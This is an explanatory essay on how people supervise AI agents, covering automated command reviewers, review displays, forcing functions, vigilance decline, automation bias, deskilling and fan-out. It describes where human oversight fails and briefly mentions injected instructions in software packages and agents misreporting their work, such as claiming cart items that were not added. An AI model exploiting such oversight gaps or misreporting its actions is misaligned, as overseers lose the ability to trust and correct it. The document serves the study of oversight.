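The strongest argument for an automated reviewer is that many people have already stopped reviewing actions themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues also report that tedious approvals push users towards giving the agent full access. These people review almost nothing, so a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands is an improvement for them.

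Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe and that auto mode is a better solution, but he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. How much that matters depends on how many dangerous commands agents propose. The testers missed 86%, so auto mode would lose its advantage if agents working without interruptions attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic reports that company users of auto mode submit only about 25% more code changes. Still, being eight times safer than an inattentive person may not be enough when a mistake would ruin a company.

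Willison worries even more about instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, such as a software package containing an instruction to install something malicious. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This also protects against ordinary mistakes, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company that uses auto mode, still forbid the most dangerous commands.

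Another objection is that the experiment compares software with inattentive people. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every action, and in August it still recommended reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Anthropic both sells the product and ran the experiment, so an independent replication would be valuable. The surveys are separate evidence that people often approve without reading, but they can't confirm the 89% figure.

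Even enthusiastic users keep some decisions for themselves. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro goes back to manual review before the agent comments on a colleague's code. Whether a message is tactful or a refund is fair may depend on things that aren't in the commands. The shop could reasonably let an automated reviewer handle its developer's routine commands and save the clerk's attention for unusual payments. A clerk who remembers that a customer phoned to withdraw her claim can also stop a refund that looks normal from the command alone.

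## Showing the work so that a reviewer can find errors

An approval prompt often gives a person too little information to judge an action. A trace usually contains the information, but the reviewer has to find it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by agents working on websites. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three contained anything a person would need to check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

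Shorter displays of an agent's work can hide errors. Suppose an agent looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but never applies the student filter. Its summary may still describe a successful search. A link to the website doesn't help much, because the page may open without the agent's filters and search terms, and the reviewer then has to rebuild the search.

### An unnoticed assumption

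*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system with editable plans. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this calculation were wrong, compared with one of nine for ordering a pizza and five of ten for collecting recipes.

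In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

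To see how much these assumptions matter, suppose the passes cost $260, an adult's day ticket $35, and a five-year-old's $25, while the two-year-old gets in free.

| Assumption | Day tickets for four visits | Saving with passes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses $20 for the child's ticket | $360 | $100 |
| The agent uses the real price of $25 | $380 | $120 |
| The family are residents and pay $5 less per ticket | $320 | $60 |
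| They visit at weekends and pay $10 more per ticket | $500 | $240 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. The last two rows have no correct answer until somebody asks the family. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average, the highest price or the weekend price.

The agent seems to have made whichever assumption about residency took the least work. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent assumed the family weren't residents. A children's museum listed all its prices on one page, and there the agent assumed they were residents.

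### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three displays that summarised a finished run. They made the displays by hand and attached screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. Participants used each display to judge three answers, two of them wrong, and could still open the full trace.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
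|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A short explanation, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and the choices the agent made along the way | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For the aquarium, one requirement would be that the agent found the price for a five-year-old, and one assumption would be that the family lives outside Washington.

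The checklist had the highest detection rate, but this is weak evidence that it was the best design. Each display had its own tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones. The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. People also spent about a third longer with the checklist. Some found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events, and they opened the full trace more often than with the other two displays.

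### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

The third study was a better test. The researchers added the checklist to the ordinary trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement got a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the displays.

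Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from accepting two more correct answers.

When people detected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The confidence interval for this difference includes zero, so the new display may not have been faster. For the cost-benefit rule, this means the new display may have slightly reduced the time a review takes, but it left the catch rate at 54%.

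Confidence changed in a worrying way. The table gives the average rating, out of 7, when participants accepted an answer:

| Answer they accepted | Ordinary trace | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Wrong | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the answers they wrongly accepted, so a manager could have sent the low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. With the checklist, people were no longer less sure of those answers. There were only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

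The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the reviewer still saw a tick. A real system could use an independent program to check each requirement, but that program would make mistakes too. The highlighting may also have contributed. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could make incorrect ones persuasive.

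The study may have understated the benefit of the checklist, because participants could use a web browser and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". For the aquarium, those steps are to find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, multiply by four visits and subtract. The steps are the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up, so a sensible method is little evidence that the agent followed it properly. But it's much easier to judge the method than to check each step. The flowchart, which emphasized the method most, had the lowest detection rate.

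Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found similar shortcuts. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and in other studies users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's reasoning about a moral question. Readers reported an error in 69% of the examples with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound examples, so they probably noticed fewer than 39% of the missing steps. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but hardly changed how much they trusted the model.

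It's less clear that seeing a model's reasoning makes people accept more wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge answers, half of which were wrong, to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
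|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their data, the one-sided argument had this effect, but the full reasoning increased acceptance only of correct answers. People judged wrong answers best when they saw arguments on both sides. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could be due to chance. The clearest sign of persuasion is that people who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong.

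Diagrams can work well when they contain everything a reviewer needs. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Their accuracy was 85.6% with an interactive diagram and 73.5% with plain text. Interactive text, which highlighted the numbers and showed one step at a time, reached 80.6%, so the diagram itself accounts for less than half of the gain. Reviewers can see a wrong multiplication in such a diagram, but they can't tell from a box labelled "find the child's price" whether the agent found it. On easier questions, *ReTrace* (2025) found no real benefit from diagrams. People judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with diagrams and 17 of 18 with the raw text, though some felt more confident with the diagrams.

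### Making the reviewer think first

A better display helps only if the reviewer uses it. A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think before deciding. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

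| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but people still did much worse on the questions where the advice was bad than people with no AI. Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, presumably because people rejected more of the good advice too. None of the designs was clearly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

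Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The clearer pattern is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its review screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer may therefore choose one that leads them to miss more errors. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

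Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made people more inclined to accept a machine's mistakes.

Reviewing an AI's plan is closer to the work of supervising an agent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

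The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that approach. But the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the prompt helps people find errors. In separate interviews, though, the prompts often led people to read parts of the plan and source documents that they had skipped.

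The kitchen shop could have a clerk read the complaint and the order, record "refund" or "no refund", and only then see the model's decision. This takes little extra time because the clerk has to read both documents anyway. Working out the answer first would be impractical for a six-hour agent run, but the reviewer could still write down one or two expectations, such as a rough total, before opening the result.

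Requiring such a step for all 400 daily requests would probably backfire. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that adding a forcing step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time for the most serious cases. The shop could require the step only for ovens and other expensive items.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

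Since the checklist in the third study didn't help people catch more errors, a designer can't promise that a better screen will raise the catch rate. There is still a good case for showing the information that reviewers most often miss, provided it's quick to check. For the cracked blender, the screen might show:

| Item | Status | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reported the damage within 30 days | Confirmed | The complaint and the delivery record |
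| The photograph shows a cracked jug | Not found, because the file didn't open | The failed tool call |
| The complaint is about the latest order, not the earlier one | Assumed | Both orders |
| Refund instead of replacement | Plan changed, because the blender is out of stock | The old plan and the stock record |

Assumptions that could change the result should come first, ideally with the effect of each one. "Saves $120, or $60 if you live in Washington" takes seconds to read and gives the family a reason to correct the agent. But a model can't list an assumption it hasn't identified, and two participants in the third study were rightly suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions.

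The screen should also distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that the agent looked for and didn't find. In the second study, one participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays gave an impression of unjustified confidence. At the shop, a clerk who knows that the photograph didn't open can ask for another one.

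Each claim needs a link to its evidence, and the evidence should come from the tool or website rather than from the agent's description. In the pizza task, one participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Links also make checking quicker. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

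HANSEL, a system by Zhang and colleagues, opens the pages an agent relied on, keeps the agent's filters and search terms in place, and highlights the relevant parts. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong city can correct the search on that page. In a study with 14 people, the system reduced the time and effort they spent on tasks they completed correctly, but that comparison doesn't measure whether they caught more errors. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so reviewers still need access to the full trace.

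When a plan changes during a run, the reviewer should see the old and new versions of the changed steps, with the reason for the change. Three participants in the first study asked for a clearer view of such changes. Without that view, a clerk who approved a replacement on Friday has to reread the whole plan on Monday to discover that the replacement is now a refund.

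## What supervision costs the person

Supervising an agent takes reading time, and each question the agent asks interrupts the person's other work. Attention falls during long periods of watching. People also lose track of what the system is doing, and over months they may lose the skill they need to judge it. In the cost-benefit rule, interruptions raise the cost of a review, while poorer attention, awareness and skill lower the catch rate.

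### Returning to interrupted work

After an interruption, people need a moment to remember what they were doing. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured this delay in 96 students playing a computer game about supplying tanks with fuel and ammunition. Ten times in every 20 minutes, the screen switched to a different task for 30 to 45 seconds. When the game came back, the students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first move, compared with the usual 1.9 seconds between moves.

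Altmann and Trafton explain that the memory of a goal fades while a person concentrates on something else, and that a cue helps bring it back. With eight seconds' warning, students who could still see the game until the interruption began resumed faster than students who saw a blank screen. With two or four seconds' warning, seeing the game made no difference. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested interruptions of up to a minute and found that people resumed more slowly after longer and more demanding ones. A demanding interruption leaves less capacity to keep the old goal in mind. Most of the forgetting seems to happen early, so a three-minute interruption may be little worse than a 30-second one.

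Two extra seconds per interruption would hardly matter to a clerk at the kitchen shop, since even 400 interruptions a day would add up to only about 13 minutes. But the clerk may lose more time than the students did, because their game came back exactly as they had left it, and a clerk who was writing to a supplier may have to reread the letter. If rereading took a minute, at $30 an hour, the cost of a review would rise from $3 to $3.50, and the break-even catch rate from about 34% to 39%.

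Some studies have found that interruptions add little to total working time, or even reduce it. People may work more efficiently between interruptions to make up for them. That extra effort may be tiring, but measurements of working time wouldn't show the tiredness.

### Watching for rare errors

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his "clock test", people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern,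 now called the vigilance decrement.

Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes two leading explanations. One is that continuous work uses up a limited supply of attention, and the other is that the mind wanders. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, consider the question open after more than 75 years of research.

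The decline often happens because people become less willing to report a signal, not because they become worse at seeing one. They may have learned how rare signals are. The National Academies' review links a real loss of sensitivity to especially demanding tasks, such as those with fast events or a heavy memory load. Approving an agent's commands can involve both. People also miss more signals when harmless events arrive faster, even if signals remain the same share of all events. A faster agent may therefore be harder to supervise even if it makes no more mistakes per action.

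In some experiments under other conditions, people monitored six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. In an air traffic control study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, 48 men monitored 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours. They became slower to detect signals over time only when monitoring 16 targets.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That goes further than Mackworth's results, since people on a long watch still detect many signals. If the shop's clerk caught 50% of wrong refunds instead of 60%, review would still save about $1.56 per request. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session. Bainbridge's remedy was an automatic alarm for rare faults. This is sensible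 for an agent too, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

### Losing track of the run

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, defined situation awareness as noticing what is happening around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people on a navigation task that an expert system had partly or fully automated. People with full automation had poorer awareness, and poor awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed.

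People who do a job themselves build up this understanding as they work. Bainbridge describes factory operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process before taking control. They kept in mind predictions and decisions about the process, more than the readings themselves. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has none of this understanding. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

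Suppose a clerk takes over the cracked-blender case just before payment. The screen shows a refund of $120. A clerk who had handled the case from the start would also know that the customer has two orders, that the photograph didn't open and that replacements are out of stock. The new clerk can find all this in the trace, which takes time, but the refund can wait. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, and pausing a run is one way to do this. During a pause, lost awareness means extra reading. Lost awareness is more dangerous when an agent is changing a live system and the damage grows while the person catches up.

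Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make supervision harder because a user has to follow the agent's plan, tools and results while also pursuing their own goal. They cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

### Automation bias and the irony of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it can affect the first case of the day as much as the last. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Doctors with training in how AI works still followed bad advice, so knowing about the problem isn't enough to prevent it.

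The bias is hard to overcome partly because accepting the suggestion is usually correct. If the shop's model is right on 95% of refunds, a clerk who accepts everything is also right 95% of the time. To do better, the clerk has to be right more often than the model when the two disagree, which requires knowing the work well.

This is where Bainbridge's "irony of automation" comes in. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, including dealing with failures. The better the system works, the less practice people get, and the more unusual the cases are when they finally have to step in. Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect trouble:

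- Physical skills fade without use. An operator who was once an expert may make a fault worse, and then can't tell whether the process or their own last action is to blame.
- People recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results.
- The first people to supervise a system learned the job by doing it. Their successors won't have that experience.

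The shop's current clerks decided refunds themselves for years, but someone hired next year may only ever click "approve". Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge was writing about factories and aircraft, but the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 Polish study compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The patients or the working conditions might also have changed between the two periods, so Sánchez treats the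 result as a warning sign rather than proof.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
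|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the adjusted result for the experienced doctors is consistent with a final detection rate from about 23% to 31%, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. These studies don't settle whether AI erodes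 an established skill.

The result on learning a new skill is clearer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

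The programmers who had used AI scored lower on the quiz. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI users finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to a reviewer's job. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and they probably learned from doing so.

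Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
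| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which require even less thought from the user, but they didn't test any.

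Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. It also cites trials with 1,222 people in total in which AI help improved immediate results but lowered later performance without it. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and the losses among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal, although the researchers didn't assign anyone to a particular way of using it.

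### Measuring workload

The most widely used measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. The person then looks at every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight. A clerk at the shop might answer like this:

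| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 |

Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 65. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, which here is 50, so comparing two scores requires knowing which method produced each.

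The ratings are most useful for comparing two versions of the same job. By themselves, they can be misleading. A clerk who stops reading the complaints will report less effort, so a low effort score can mean that the job is easy or that the clerk isn't checking. The performance scale records the clerk's own opinion, which leaves out any errors the clerk didn't notice. One score for a whole shift also averages hours of boredom with a few frantic minutes.

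In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants with AI found the task easier but learned less from it. They also rated their own learning lower, so self-report was still of some use.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching how reviewers behave. Attention may be falling if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, or if a reviewer stops asking for more information. Each sign can have an innocent explanation; for example, clerks also get faster with experience. Timing people is also workplace surveillance, and clerks who know they are being timed can leave a page open without reading it. The shop would learn more by combining these records with the share of planted errors that clerks catch.

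### The "brain fry" survey

In early 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues) defines “brain fry” as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry". The figure excludes workers who don't use AI, and it counts anyone who had ever felt this way, so it doesn't show how many people are struggling at a given time. Respondents also had to decide whether AI had caused their exhaustion, which people can't easily judge after a day of using it.

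Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports how work that required a lot of AI oversight differed from other work:

| Measure | Difference with high oversight |
|---|---|
| Mental effort | 14% higher |
| Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| Information overload | 19% higher |

The 14% in this table is unrelated to the 14% of workers who reported brain fry. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. At most about 210 people reported brain fry, so the true gap could plausibly be from about two to 16 percentage points. Workers with brain fry also reported making more mistakes, both minor and serious.

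Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, however, reports lower burnout among workers who used AI to spend less time on routine, repetitive tasks. This is compatible with the brain fry result, because burnout is a lasting condition caused by stress at work, while brain fry can pass by the next day. Both results fit the idea that AI helps people when it removes dull work but tires them when it adds decisions.

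A cross-sectional survey, which questions people only once, can't show that oversight causes fatigue. Companies may give the most AI oversight to people who already have the hardest jobs. Tired people may also rate the same amount of oversight as more demanding. To separate these explanations, an employer could randomly assign some teams to supervise agents and measure everyone's fatigue before and after.

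### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these costs into a single argument. Good supervision requires critical thinking, an up-to-date understanding of the run and knowledge of the job. Long use of automation weakens all three, and current agents do little to help people maintain them. They conclude that supervising an agent makes a person worse at supervising it.

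People's attention can fall within a session while supervising a model, and many experiments show people accepting bad suggestions. Shen and Tamkin's results support the claim that beginners learn less when AI does the work, but the evidence that experienced people lose existing skills is mixed. None of these studies tested whether people become worse at catching errors after supervising agents for months.

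Most of the research on whether AI erodes people's skills concerns people who use it to do a task, which isn't quite the same as supervising it. Unlike a programmer who asks for finished code and practises very little, a clerk who works through each complaint before judging the model's decision practises a lot, and may even improve by seeing unusual cases. The argument that supervisors will lose skill is strongest for those who mostly click "approve", and even for them it is still a prediction.

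One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to read, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They also cite complaints from users and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study is poor evidence here, because writing an essay isn't supervision and less brain activity during an easier task doesn't necessarily mean a lasting loss.

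Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools and explanations are only part of the answer. Explanations help only people who still have the knowledge and energy to question them, and no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. A checklist did not change how often Magentic-UI users caught problems, which supports the paper's caution.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that laws and safety rules require human oversight now. They add that training on people's approval is no substitute for supervision, because the model also learns from careless approvals.

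Their remedies don't depend on the strongest version of the argument:

| Remedy | What it involves | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The reviewer gives their own view or answers a short question before approving | Mixed results in experiments with forcing designs |
| Batching | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Longer waits, and a temptation to skim |
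| Breaks and shifts | Nobody supervises for too long, and several people share long runs | More staff, and a handover each time |
| Rotation | People move between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Each change of task has its own restart cost |
| Practice without AI | People regularly do the underlying job themselves | Slower work |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving, and has no target for volume | Hard to arrange in a small company |

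Breaks have been supported by evidence the longest, since Mackworth found that shorter watches, rest and feedback all improved detection. Batching requests reduces interruptions. If an automatic screen sends the shop's clerk 54 requests a day and the clerk needs a minute after each one to get back to other work, handling them in four batches would save 50 minutes a day. Customers might wait two hours longer for an answer, which is acceptable for a refund but not when an agent can't continue without the answer.

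Practice without AI is the most direct response to fading skill. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly recommended a short period of manual control in every shift. The shop could have clerks decide 20 of the day's 400 requests without seeing the model's answer, which would take 100 minutes a day at five minutes each. New clerks would learn the job, and every case where the clerk and the model disagreed would be worth reviewing.

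## How many runs one person can supervise

Agents can often work for minutes or hours without help, so one person can keep several runs going and help each one when needed. The number of runs one person can keep going at once is called the fan-out, an idea from research on people who operate several robots.

### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) bases fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot, or here a run, can be left unattended and still perform acceptably. Interaction time is how long the person spends on it at each visit, including working out what is going on.

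Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 12 minutes between visits and each visit takes three minutes, one person can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 runs, a number called the fan-out. While one run works for 12 minutes, the person has time to visit each of the other four.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A robot that moves at half speed can go twice as long without help, but it gets no more done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that works independently for longer if its user writes the instructions in formal logic, but writing them could easily take more time than it saves. The same can be true of writing a very detailed specification for an agent.

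Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports intervention times of only 23.9 and 13.8 seconds, but people also had to follow the agent between interventions. Olsen and Goodrich suggest calculating interaction time from the fan-out, and Olsen and Wood take a similar approach in *Fan-out*. The shop could add runs until the amount of work a clerk completes stops increasing. If that happens at four runs with a neglect time of 12 minutes, each visit effectively takes 12/(4 − 1) = 4 minutes, even if the clerk has the review screen open for only one minute.

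### When several runs need help at once

The formula assumes that a run never has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time for people who supervise unmanned aircraft:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting per visit, fan-out falls from 5 to 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4. The formula counts waiting as time the person spends on the run, so it gives a cautious upper limit rather than a prediction.

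Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft. An aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another one, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. Users of one display, which warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft.

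Waiting time also depends on the number of runs, so a designer can't choose it separately. In the next table, the averages are still 12 and 3 minutes, but the individual times vary randomly.

| Runs | Runs working, on average | Average wait per visit | Person's time taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 minutes | 55% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 minutes | 69% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.7 minutes | 80% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5.4 minutes | 88% |
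| 8 | 3.9 | 9.8 minutes | 97% |

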